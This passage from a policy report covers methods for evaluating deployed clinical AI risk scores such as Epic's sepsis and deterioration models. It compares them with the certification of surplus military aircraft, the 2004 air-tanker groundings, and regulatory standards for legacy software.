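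2. Recover the inputs as they stood at the time. If a nurse drew blood at 8:00 and the result arrived at 9:10, a score calculated at 8:30 could not have used it, even though the finished record may show it under 8:00. The Deterioration Index uses only the latest value of each measurement, so one misplaced result can move the score a long way. A hospital that stored the scores as the model produced them can skip this step, but only for the version it was running.

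3. Define the outcome before looking at the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, although neither the patients nor the model had changed.

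4. Run the model and decide what to count. The reviewer should first check that the replay reproduces any scores the hospital did store. The next choice is between judging each patient once, by the highest score, and judging every prediction. Tuttle and colleagues did both for the second sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged by patient, it had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Judged by prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The first count suits a daily list of patients to watch, and the second is closer to what a nurse experiences when the alerts keep coming.

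5. Compare hospitals and groups of patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency patients who went home. Few of them had sepsis, and a model can earn a high AUC largely by ranking such patients low. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among emergency patients whom the hospital admitted, for whom the prediction matters more.

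Differences between hospitals can be just as large. Patel and colleagues list one study in which the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer or more illnesses at once. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) found in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* that the Deterioration Index performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, few of whom may appear in a single-hospital study.

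### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without extra treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of the 40 from getting worse. The hospital's records then show 25 patients who got worse and 75 apparent false alarms, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 25% instead of 40%. More effective treatment would lower the apparent value further.

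Measured sensitivity also falls. If the hospital had 1,000 patients and another 60 got worse without an alert, the model flagged 40 of the 100 who would have got worse without intervention, a sensitivity of 40%. But intervention prevented 15 of those cases, so the records show only 85 patients who got worse, 25 of them with an alert, which gives 29%. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that standard accuracy measures assume alerts are "silent" and change nothing.

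A reviewer who can estimate how many cases the alerts prevented can correct both figures. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive formulas that, in this example, come to:

- true positive predictive value = observed value + prevented cases ÷ alerts = 25% + 15/100 = 40%
- true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases ÷ (observed cases + prevented cases) = 1 − 60/(85 + 15) = 40%

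The reviewer has to get the number of prevented cases from outside the alert data. In the simplest version, the reviewer multiplies the number of additional patients staff treated once the model was running by how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk. If staff used to treat 50 of every 1,000 patients and now treat 100, and treatment cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, the alerts prevented 50 × 0.30 = 15 cases per 1,000 patients.

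In simulations, Ansari and colleagues recovered the true figures even where the observed positive predictive value was off by about 65%, but doing so with real records would be harder. The estimate of the treatment's effect has the same weakness as the hospital studies of hydroxychloroquine, because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons the record may not show. The formulas also assume that each patient gets one prediction and that staff react only to alerts. But Epic's models produce a new score every 15 or 20 minutes, and staff who can see the scores may act before any alert.

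Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them for a patient who would otherwise not have met this definition, and the case then counts as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four were already using alerts from the old version, so the comparison does not measure the effect of first introducing alerts.

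### When the inputs come too late

A model can appear accurate because its inputs reflect what doctors already suspect, a problem researchers call label leakage. The first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The score then rises before the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis, and the model appears to have predicted it.

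In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The hospital had stored the model's scores, so they did not need to rerun it. They calculated its accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The last calculation used only scores from before staff first ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis).

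| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appears very accurate in the first row, but in the last it ranks patients no better than chance. The middle row shows the usual way to test a sepsis model, but it still overstates the model's accuracy, because in 85% of sepsis cases staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

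Part of the drop is expected, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so late inputs seem to explain only some of the decline. The third test may also be slightly too strict, because a doctor can order fluids or a lactate test without suspecting sepsis.

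The second version does much better on this test. In the four health systems, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a bigger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

Nobody seems to have run the same check on the Deterioration Index for COVID-19 patients. Singh and colleagues excluded scores recorded after a patient deteriorated, but kept those recorded after staff became worried. The index takes into account how much oxygen the patient needs, which partly reflects what nurses and doctors have already noticed. Some of the 40 correct warnings at Michigan may therefore have come after staff already knew the patient was at risk.

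### Which remedies remain after deployment

The cleanest way to test a model without its scores affecting care is to run it silently, so that nobody sees the scores. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. both tested the second sepsis model this way. Once staff rely on a model's alerts, testing it silently means taking those alerts away. Hospitals can still run a replacement silently alongside the old model, but the old model's alerts will still affect the patients in the test.

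A reviewer may get much the same benefit from old records. Many hospitals have years of data from before they installed a model, so the reviewer can run it on patients whose care its alerts did not affect. Records from before a new disease appeared do not help with that disease, but hospitals that treated COVID-19 patients without the Deterioration Index could supply suitable records if these include the same inputs. This seems the most useful option for the index, if Epic or a hospital still has the 2020 version. The problem of late inputs would remain, so the reviewer would also have to discard scores from after staff had reacted.

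In a staggered rollout, hospitals start using a model at different times, preferably in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Once every hospital has the model, its rollout can no longer be staggered, but an upgrade or a withdrawal can be. The organisations still using the first sepsis model could switch to the second version in random order. That would show whether patients do better with the second version than with the first, but not whether either is better than no model.

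A hospital that stored its scores and logged its alerts can still use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The design suits a hospital that kept to one threshold. It works less well if staff could see the scores and worried almost as much about patients just below the threshold as about those just above it, or if scores fluctuate so much that many patients eventually cross it. Singh and colleagues found large swings in the Deterioration Index between consecutive 15-minute readings.

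Another option is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients. This gives the most reliable answer and is technically possible at any time, but Ansari and colleagues note that once alerts are part of normal care, withholding them may put patients at risk. This ethical objection is weaker for models like the first sepsis model, since there was little evidence that its alerts helped.

Any trial of this kind tests the model together with the way staff use it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of one model that predicts nausea after surgery. The software helped anaesthetists decide what to do in a cluster-randomised trial and gave them instructions in a later before-and-after study, and the results were very different. A reviewer who finds that a hospital's alerts made no difference should therefore check what instructions they gave staff before attributing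 the result to the model.

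## Military aircraft admitted to civil use after the war

After the Second World War, the US government sold military aircraft to civilians. The armed forces had flown these aircraft for years, but no civil authority had checked their designs. Similarly, Epic's risk scores had been in use for years before outsiders tested them.

A civil aircraft in the United States needs two certificates. The aviation authority issues a type certificate when it finds that a design meets the airworthiness rules, and an airworthiness certificate when it finds that a particular aircraft matches that design and is fit to fly. Military aircraft need neither. In 1946 the government was offering many surplus aircraft for sale, civil operators needed more aircraft, and manufacturers were not yet ready to supply them. If regulators had required full civil certification, many usable surplus aircraft would have been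 scrapped.

### From a limited category to the ordinary rules

Regulators first addressed surplus military aircraft by creating the "limited" category in November 1946. According to the Federal Aviation Agency's *Aircraft Airworthiness; Surplus Military Aircraft* (1963), a later proposal to change the rules, a surplus type could get a certificate if its military service record was satisfactory and the aircraft were well preserved, in good repair and safe to fly. The owner could not carry passengers or cargo for hire. This restriction was reasonable because the evidence for these aircraft was weaker than for a civil design.

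Regulators meant the limited category to deal with a temporary shortage, and they closed it to applications made after 1947. After that, the buyer of a surplus aircraft could either use the "restricted" category, which allowed only special purposes such as crop spraying, or meet the full civil code as it stood on the day of the application. The code grew stricter as the industry learned more, so an unchanged design became harder to certify under it every year. By 1963 the agency accepted that the cost of meeting it could be prohibitive.

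It proposed judging surplus aircraft by earlier versions of the code. It argued that this was fair, among other reasons, because many civil aircraft were still flying under requirements set many years before. Surplus aircraft that qualified could carry passengers and cargo for hire like any other civil aircraft.

### What the present rule requires

The agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adopted the rule in 1964. It survives as section 21.27 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, still uses it in training. Its paragraphs work as follows:

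- (a) An applicant is entitled to an ordinary type certificate for an aircraft that was designed and built in the United States and that a US armed force accepted for operational use and later declared surplus. The applicant must show that it meets the rules listed in paragraph (f).
- (b) If the aircraft is the military counterpart of a certificated civil type, the applicant can instead meet the rules that applied to the civil version.
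- (c) Engines and propellers do not need separate certificates if their military qualification, acceptance and service record show substantially the same level of airworthiness.
- (d) The FAA may excuse an applicant from strict compliance with a particular requirement if compliance would be a severe burden and the applicant's alternative is about as safe. In judging this, it may rely on experience that satisfied the armed forces.
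- (e) The FAA may add special conditions or later requirements if the listed rules would not make the aircraft safe enough.
- (f) A table sets out which version of the code applies.

The main entries for aeroplanes in that table are:

| Type of aeroplane | If the military accepted it by | It must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Small, piston engines | 15 May 1956 | Part 3 of the old Civil Air Regulations, as of 15 May 1956 |
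| Large, piston engines | 25 August 1955 | Part 4b, as of 25 August 1955 |
| Large, turbine engines | 1 October 1959 | Part 4b, as of 1 October 1959 |

Later aircraft must meet the rules that were in force when the military accepted the first aircraft of the model, according to the copy of the section on the aviation website RisingUp. A large jet that entered service in 1970 would have to meet the rules of 1970, even if its owner applied today. A large piston-engined transport from 1943 benefits less, because it has to meet rules from 1955.

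Service experience has a narrower role here than it had in 1946. It can replace proof for engines and propellers, and it can support an exception to a particular requirement, but it is no longer enough to certify the whole aircraft. Under the 1963 proposal, a service record for an engine or propeller should normally contain a summary of every accident in which the part was a probable cause, the hours of operation, and all relevant military technical orders. The applicant had to ask the military for these, and if the military refused, the agency's regional office would try to get them.

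The flight hours let a regulator turn the accident count into a rate, and the technical orders show which faults the military found and what it did about them. If an AI supplier offers past use as evidence, a regulator could reasonably ask for equivalent records of use, accidents, and faults and how they were handled. The next case, legacy software, considers how much hours of use can prove.

### The C-46: from surplus sale to emergency limits

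The Curtiss C-46 Commando was a twin-engined transport known for the wartime airlift over the Himalayas. Curtiss built more than 3,000. After the war, the War Assets Administration, which sold surplus government property, worked with the Air Force to make C-46s available to civilian operators. General Aviation News' *Commandos go civilian* (2019) reports that several companies, including Curtiss-Wright and Slick Airways, held type certificates for civil versions.

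The C-46 carried passengers under a "normal" category certificate, based on Part 3 of the code, rather than under the stricter transport category. In 1963 the agency proposed applying Part 3 only to aeroplanes of up to 12,500 pounds, far below the 48,000 pounds that a C-46 could weigh.

The difference between the categories mattered most when an engine failed. Under the transport rules, an aircraft had to climb at a minimum rate after losing one engine at the worst point of its take-off run. The calculation assumed that the failed engine's propeller was windmilling, or still turning in the airflow and causing drag. The minimum rate rose with the square of the aircraft's stalling speed. Extra weight raised the stalling speed, and therefore the required rate, while also making the aircraft climb more slowly.

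According to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Application of Certain Transport Category Performance Requirements to the C-46 Type Aircraft* (1952), the C-46, at 48,000 pounds, was the only large multi-engined aircraft in general passenger use that did not meet the transport-category performance requirements. The Board, which made the safety rules for airlines at the time, noted that the DC-3 and the Lockheed 18 also had no transport-category certificates, because they were older than the category. Both still met its performance requirements at sea level, so the C-46's lack of a certificate did not by itself make it a worse aircraft than the others, but its performance did.

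The Board had proposed a lower weight limit in July 1951. Some of those affected protested and asked for a hearing. The hearing was still unfinished when three C-46s had accidents within 50 days. Two of the accidents killed 82 people. On 31 January 1952 the Board declared an emergency and cut the maximum weight for passenger flights to 45,000 pounds, with three days' notice.

The evidence for this was mixed. C-46s flown by "irregular" carriers, which did not run scheduled services, had had 39 accidents since 1947. By the best estimates, these carriers flew the aircraft 32.6 million miles in 1950 and 1951, with 6.4 accidents per 10 million miles, or about 21 in total. The Board called this rate unnecessarily high and out of line with other aircraft, but gave no figures for the others.

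Only seven of the 39 accidents involved the loss of an engine, and only five of those happened on take-off, the situation the climb requirement addresses. The Board attributed all five at least partly to inadequate maintenance. Pilot error was a factor in 24 of the 39. Two Board members, Josh Lee and Joseph Adams, dissented because the new limit would not have prevented any of the accidents used to justify it. They wanted to wait for the hearing to finish.

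The majority admitted that the record did not conclusively show that weight alone caused any one accident. It argued that a lighter aircraft performs better and is easier to fly safely, whatever goes wrong. This argument seems enough to justify a temporary limit, especially as several carriers were already flying at about 45,000 pounds. It would have been a weak basis for a permanent limit, but the Board said it was not deciding the final standard.

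The hearing examiner had mentioned three possible weight limits, 45,400, 44,300 and 43,600 pounds, depending on whose data one trusted. The Board compromised on 45,000 pounds, which it considered fair but acknowledged was not exact. It also made the test easier by assuming that the pilot had feathered the failed engine's propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag.

### Recertifying the C-46

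The permanent solution took five years. From 1954 a series of special rules required passenger C-46s to be modified and recertificated in the transport category, but the Civil Aeronautics Board kept extending the deadline. When it moved the deadline from April to July 1956, it asked for a schedule of the modifications and did not get one. The Board's *Application of Transport Category Requirements to C-46 Type Airplanes* (1956) set a final date of 1 January 1957. Two companies already had type certificates for a modified aircraft, but only a few operators had contracts for the work. Operators had previously needed to show only "genuine and diligent efforts", but from mid-July 1956 they could keep flying passengers only if they had a firm contract to complete the work before the deadline.

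From 1957, the Board allowed the easier climb test, which assumed a feathered propeller, only if the aircraft had an approved device that either feathered the propeller automatically or automatically showed which engine had failed. The Board dropped the requirement for a bird-proof windshield. For many other requirements, the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics could allow deviations where literal compliance was extremely difficult and service experience with the C-46 justified it.

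Cargo aircraft followed a separate path:

| Date | Passenger C-46s | Cargo C-46s outside the transport category |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1952 | 48,000 lb | 48,000 lb |
| From 3 February 1952 | 45,000 lb | No change |
| July 1956 | 44,300 lb provisionally, or 45,300 lb with certain modified propellers | No change |
| From 1 January 1957 | Transport-category certificate required | No change |
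| From 1 January 1965 | Transport-category certificate required | 48,000 lb with improved engines, otherwise 45,000 lb |

The Federal Aviation Agency thought that cargo C-46s could fly with reasonable safety without meeting the full transport rules, but it wanted better fire protection and better engine cooling for flights on one engine (*C-46 Nontransport Category Airplane Cargo Operations*, 1964).

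Alaskan operators objected that they had trouble keeping engines warm. In winter they could hardly get the cylinder heads of the old engines above 140 to 150 degrees, and the new engines would run colder still. Their experience was good evidence about cooling in Alaska, so the agency let them keep the old engines at the higher weight, but only for flights within the state and only if they showed that cooling was adequate there.

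Old test records were also useful. In 1941 and 1942, government engineers had tested fire extinguishers on an engine housing of the CW-20 type, the Curtiss design that the C-46 was based on. More than 20 years later, an airline association compared the published results with an extinguishing system already in use on C-46s. The agency then accepted systems that performed at least as well as the existing one, without requiring the fire tests to be repeated.

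Even with new limits, safety still depended on operators to observe them and on mechanics to find faults. *Crash of a Curtiss C-46A-30-CU Commando at McGuire AFB*, a Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives page covering several accidents, includes an investigation report on a C-46 that took off 401 pounds over the passenger limit. Another report in the same archives, on a Resort Airlines C-46 that crashed in 1953, found that mechanics had removed both elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, during an inspection that July. No inspection between then and the crash detected the excessive wear.

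### The air tankers that lost their wings

After the war the C-46 went on doing transport work. Other surplus aircraft became air tankers, which drop fire retardant on or around wildfires. They had to fly low through rough air with heavy loads and manoeuvre sharply, none of which their designers had planned for.

On 17 June 2002 a Lockheed C-130A, an early model of the Hercules transport, lost both wings while dropping retardant near Walker, California. On 18 July a Consolidated P4Y-2 Privateer, a wartime Navy patrol bomber also known as the PB4Y-2, lost its left wing near Estes Park, Colorado. Both crashes killed everyone on board. Both aircraft belonged to a Wyoming company, Hawkins and Powers, and were fighting fires for the US Forest Service.

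The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reviewed these crashes together with an earlier one near Pearblossom, California. The main findings are in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the agencies concerned:

| | Pearblossom, 1994 | Walker, 2002 | Estes Park, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | C-130A | C-130A | P4Y-2 |
| Deaths | 3 | 3 | 2 |
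| Delivered to the military | 1957 | 1957 | 1944 |
| Military flight hours | 19,547 | 19,547 | Unknown |
| Later flight hours | 742 | 2,316 | At least 8,200 |
| Length of fatigue cracks found | 0.6 and 0.8 inches | 12 inches | About 21 inches |
| What covered the crack | A reinforcing plate | A reinforcing plate | The retardant tanks |

Fatigue cracks grow under repeated loads, even if each load is far too small to break the part. In all three aircraft, an inspector could not see the cracks from outside. On the Privateer, the tanks fitted for its new use hid the crack. The company's inspection programmes for its two aircraft included general visual checks but no special examination of the most heavily stressed parts of the wings.

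Investigators first blamed the Pearblossom crash on an explosion, relying on witnesses, according to Douglas Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator. After the Walker crash, NTSB staff went back to the Pearblossom site, found more metal pieces and examined them in a laboratory. In 2004, ten years after the Pearblossom crash, the NTSB changed its finding to fatigue. An accurate finding in the 1990s might have led someone to look under the same reinforcing plates on the aircraft that crashed at Walker.

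No military flight hours or maintenance records were available for the Privateer. Records existed for the Hercules aircraft, but they did not agree. In the letter, the NTSB said the Pearblossom aircraft left military service in 1978 and the Walker aircraft in 1986. In its testimony to Congress it reversed the years, as do the accident summaries in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. It also told Congress that the Pearblossom aircraft had flown 677 hours since leaving the military, 65 fewer than in the letter.

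### Why a good military record did not carry over

These tankers flew in the restricted category under section 21.25(a)(2), not with certificates under section 21.27. Section 21.25(a)(2) covers aircraft built to military requirements, accepted by the armed forces and later modified for a special purpose. The applicant must show that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe under the limits set for its intended use. In a letter that the NTSB quotes, the FAA said that its approval of such designs was "primarily based on military records and service history". The operating limits kept the aircraft away from populated areas, but typically added no maintenance beyond what the military had required.

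The military's experience came from a different kind of flying than firefighting. In 1974 NASA compared firefighting aircraft with commercial transports. The firefighting aircraft had exceeded both the maximum load expected in service and the higher load the structure was designed to survive. The transports, with almost six times as many flight hours, had never reached the first limit in manoeuvres. Loads of 2.0 to 2.4 times the force of gravity were almost 1,000 times as frequent in firefighting as in commercial transport.

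The Canadian company Conair had calculated that an hour of firefighting did as much damage to one of its tankers, the Fokker F27, as 5.7 hours of ordinary transport flying, and had shortened the inspection intervals accordingly. Nobody had established such a factor for the C-130A. If 5.7 had been right for that aircraft too, the Walker tanker's 2,316 hours after military service would have aged it as much as about 13,200 hours of transport flying.

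An industry report issued in March 2004 put less weight on the extreme loads and suggested that most of the damage came from very large numbers of fairly small ones. That would change what inspectors should look for. Under either explanation, though, an hour of flying over a fire could not be counted as equivalent to an hour of flying in the Air Force. The industry group also agreed with the NTSB that the loads in firefighting remained largely unknown.

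Maintenance also changed in civil use. As its C-130As aged, the Air Force began to refurbish the centre section of the wing every 42 months. Mechanics removed every skin panel, tested it for hidden cracks and replaced it if they found any. The Walker aircraft had a refurbishment about 1,500 flight hours before it retired. This work therefore contributed to its good military record, but the later owner's maintenance programme included nothing comparable.

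Herlihy disputed the emphasis on airworthiness. In a statement submitted by Neptune Aviation, a tanker operator, he said that the Pearblossom aircraft had been flying almost 40 knots above its speed limit, in turbulence, when its wing failed. He added that human error causes most aircraft accidents and that the NTSB had condemned a whole industry on the evidence of a few crashes. The speed may well explain why the wing broke that day, but it is a less convincing explanation for the existing cracks or the two later crashes. His objection to judging the whole industry is stronger, because the NTSB had not inspected the rest of the fleet.

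People move AI systems between uses in much the same way, as when hospitals used Epic's deterioration score on COVID-19 patients, or when an army rushes software into a weapon. Before counting the earlier use as evidence, a reviewer needs to know how the conditions differ and which safeguards, such as regular checks by the first owner's staff, did not move with the system.

### Nobody was in charge of the whole aircraft

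The FAA's maintenance and airworthiness rules mostly do not apply to firefighting for the government, which counts as a "public" operation. The same tanker might spend three months of the year flying for the Forest Service and the other nine doing civil work under FAA oversight, but that oversight did not account for the stress of firefighting.

The Forest Service and the Department of the Interior had assumed the FAA was determining airworthiness. The NTSB concluded that the two agencies were themselves responsible for it and that their oversight was inadequate. At a hearing in June 2004, Senator Ron Wyden called the result a "responsibility vacuum" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Firefighting Aircraft Safety*, 2018).

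Owners also had no reliable way to learn about faults. Some manufacturers had gone out of business or stopped supporting the aircraft, and the military had no incentive to send out manual updates or investigation results. FAA staff began setting up a central source for this information in the early 1990s but never finished. The NTSB asked the FAA to take on the job.

### Ending the contracts for 33 tankers

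In its letter of 23 April 2004, the NTSB recommended that the Forest Service and the Interior Department develop inspection programmes based on each aircraft's design, past use and new workload, and hire people with the expertise to oversee them. On 10 May the two agencies instead ended the contracts for all 33 of their large tankers, which were 48 years old on average.

The NTSB had not asked for this. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Questions and Answers*, the agencies' own explanation, acknowledges this and says that with the fire season starting there was "little decision space". The agencies had neither the staff nor the money to run the recommended programmes. Senator John McCain, who chaired the hearing, objected that they had been warned for years. After the 2002 crashes, the agencies had also hired Sandia National Laboratories to design inspections, most of which Sandia and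 the FAA had completed in 2003. The NTSB had said it supported that work.

Mark Rey, the Agriculture Department official responsible for the Forest Service, told the senators that the decision depended on whether a prudent person would keep flying these tankers when safer aircraft were available. He warned that a tanker could crash into a school or a housing development. His argument is serious because the agencies could not tell which wings had hidden cracks, but it depends on the other aircraft being real substitutes.

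### How some aircraft came back

On 9 June the Forest Service hired DynCorp Technical Services, an aviation contractor, to review the evidence that each tanker's owner could provide. The outcome depended largely on whether anyone had established an operational service life, the number of hours that the aircraft could safely fly.

| Aircraft | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P-3 Orion | The manufacturer had established a service life | First five cleared on 2 July 2004 and seven back in service by 12 August |
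| P-2V Neptune | None set, because the Navy retired it before developing such limits | Two returned on a limited basis in August 2004, and ten stayed grounded pending a study |
| DC-4 | Too little data to calculate a service life | Three stayed out for the rest of 2004 |

DynCorp examined the Orions' operating and maintenance records and visited the owner to inspect the aircraft, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Limited Number of Large Airtankers Recalled to Service* (2004). The company cleared the first five aircraft 23 days after the Forest Service hired it. The agencies could perhaps have ordered the same review the previous winter and begun the season with those aircraft.

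The Neptunes needed new evidence, and the two that returned in August helped supply it. They carried devices to measure the stress on their structure, could fly only over unpopulated areas and were inspected more often. According to the National Interagency Fire Center's *DC-4 Large Airtankers Remain Off Contract* (2004), a set of press releases, engineers would use the measurements to help set a service life for the other Neptunes. The government also hired Lockheed Martin, the original manufacturer, to find historical data, at a cost of about $500,000.

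An engineering study of nine Neptunes began in February 2005. The Department of the Interior's *Federal Agencies' Aerial Resources Are Ready for 2005 Fire Season* (2005) reported in May that some could safely return to service, subject to further inspections. The two already flying would go back to full service, and seven others might get contracts from July. The same document listed eight Orions that returned in 2004, one more than the August release.

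Meegan Garrett, whose company owned the three DC-4s, thought the standard was inconsistent. In Firehouse's *Three Air Tankers Sidelined Indefinitely*, she said the company had submitted an engineering study identical to one used by two Canadian operators, at least one of which still flew DC-4s on fires for the Forest Service. If she was right, the agencies were accepting from a Canadian operator the same evidence they had rejected from her company. The agencies said only that the information was inadequate.

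### What it cost to take the tankers away

The tankers had delivered about 20% of the retardant, foam and water used on fires over the previous three years. The agencies had paid nearly $30 million for them in 2003 and expected to owe the owners about $10 million for ending the contracts, according to *Large Airtanker Contract Termination* (2004), a briefing sheet. On 1 June they announced more than 100 replacement aircraft, mainly helicopters and small single-engined tankers, for about $66 million. Rey conceded that the large tankers were more cost-effective. Government Executive's *Burning Questions* (2004) reports layoffs at one of the owners, Aero Union, which had 13 of the 33 aircraft.

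The effect on fires is harder to establish. Rey said that the new fleet would keep the share of fires put out at the first attempt at nearly 99%. In their May explanation, the agencies had put that share at about 98% and accepted that more fires might escape without the tankers. Out of 10,000 fires, 200 would escape at 98% and 100 at 99%, so the difference between the agencies' own figures could mean twice as many escaped fires.

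They also had no good data on what the tankers achieved. GAO's *Wildland Fire Management* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, found that government reviews had called for data on the performance of firefighting aircraft since the 1960s. Neither agency began to collect any until 2012, so in 2004 nobody could compare the lives saved by grounding the tankers with the homes or firefighters lost without them. When asked whether they were shifting risk from pilots to crews on the ground, the agencies replied that tankers had never been available for every fire, which was true but did not answer the question.

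The shortage continued, and the number of large tankers under federal contract fell from 44 in 2002 to 8 in early 2013. Age and safety concerns contributed to the decline, which included another eight contracts that the government ended in 2011. Contracts for newer aircraft ran into delays, and the Forest Service still relied on Neptunes that were more than 50 years old on average. Their operators had trouble finding spare parts.

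One of the replacements was a converted British airliner, the BAe-146. In 2011 the board that approves tankers found that the aircraft's system for dropping retardant did not meet the required standard. The board gave the aircraft interim approval in September 2012 to collect data during that fire season. After about 300 drops, the board declined to extend the approval, citing poor performance and a problematic design. In February 2013 the committee above the board overruled the decision because the country needed the aircraft for the coming season.

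## Legacy software: what a record of past use can prove

The air tankers crashed because their wings had cracked with use. Software does not wear out this way. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program's faults are present from the start and that it fails when an input triggers one. A program that has run for ten years without trouble might therefore seem safer than an old aircraft.

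Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and industrial plant have all had to decide how much a record of past use can prove about legacy software. Legacy software is software in use whose maker cannot produce all the development records that current rules require. An AI system deployed in an emergency is likely to have the same gap in its records.

### Medical devices: closing the gaps that matter

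The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Some manufacturers had designed their software before the current version existed but still had to show that they complied with it to meet European rules. The commission added a route for them in an amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). It applies to software that a manufacturer lawfully put on sale and still sells:

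1. Collect field data. The manufacturer assesses reports of incidents and near misses from its own staff and from users.
2. Assess the risk of continued use. This covers how the software fits into the device, whether its safeguards still work, what hazardous situations could arise, and how to control each possible cause.
3. Analyse the gaps. The manufacturer compares the records it has with those the standard requires on software requirements, design structure, system testing and risk management. For each missing record, it estimates how much producing it would reduce risk, and then decides what to produce.
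4. Close those gaps under a plan that also covers how to handle any faults that come to light.
5. Document the exact version, with the reasons for continuing to use it.

The gap analysis lets manufacturers skip work that would help nobody. Suppose an old infusion pump has no description of its menus and no test of its maximum dose. Describing the menus now would not make patients safer, but testing the dose limit might. The manufacturer must have system test records even if other documents are missing. These records give the expected and actual results, the version, the configuration, the tools, the date and the tester. The manufacturer can produce them years later if it still has the software.

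The standard requires more records for software that could cause worse harm. A manufacturer may take account of safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off or a check by a nurse, so adding one can reduce the records the manufacturer needs. Similarly, it seems sensible for a reviewer to accept weaker evidence for an AI system adopted in a hurry if its output can do less damage.

The route would help less with a hospital risk score. IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device is entirely software, so a manufacturer could complete every step for a model that predicts as poorly as CLEWICU's respiratory model. The route also leaves out software that a hospital built for itself and never sold.

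### Aviation: credit for service history

Airborne software normally has to meet an industry standard called DO-178. Version B, from 1992, set 66 objectives for the most safety-critical software and fewer for the rest. Most of them concern how the developer specified, wrote and tested the program. These objectives are hard for previously developed software to meet, because it may come from another industry, a less critical aviation use or a project that followed an older standard. Its records may not match the objectives, and the developer may no longer be able to supply what is missing.

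Service history is one alternative way to meet some of the objectives. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide written for the FAA, explain that it means an unbroken period in which the software ran in a known environment while somebody recorded each failure. Whether a regulator accepts the history depends on:

- control over which version was running;
- how well users reported problems;
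- how stable and mature the software was;
- how closely the old environment matches the new one;
- the actual error rate;
- the effect of any modifications.

Ferrell and Ferrell say the idea seems simple but has proved "extremely problematic" in practice. An industry committee working on air traffic systems tried to agree on a minimum length of service for each level of criticality. It failed because the proposals came from software reliability theory, which some people did not consider mature.

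The current version, DO-178C, still allows applicants to use service history. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA by the aerospace company Thales, turned the criteria into decision charts. An applicant has to compare part numbers, connections to other equipment, operating modes, and the range and rate of incoming data, among other things. An applicant who answers "no" to any of the detailed questions about the software should reconsider using the history. Most paths through the charts end with discarding the history.

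Mutuel and colleagues also proposed an easier method, which treats the whole system as a closed box and sets a minimum period of service for each level of assurance. This method needs less detail about the software, but the result depends more on whether users noticed and reported failures.

A company's earlier development methods can also count in its favour. FAA's *AC 20 115D* allows a company to keep using methods from the DO-178B era only if they have no known deficiencies and the company has used them on certified software at least as critical as the new software. An AI supplier that skipped a documented process during an emergency could not rely on an equivalent rule.

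### Software of uncertain pedigree

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, commissioned the consultancy Adelard to study how existing software could be used in safety-related systems. Adelard's *Reports* lists two resulting publications from 2001. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises the work and recommends compiling an "evidence profile" for each piece of software. The profile includes test results, any analysis of the code or the development process, field experience, the software's size, how often it changes and how long people have used it.

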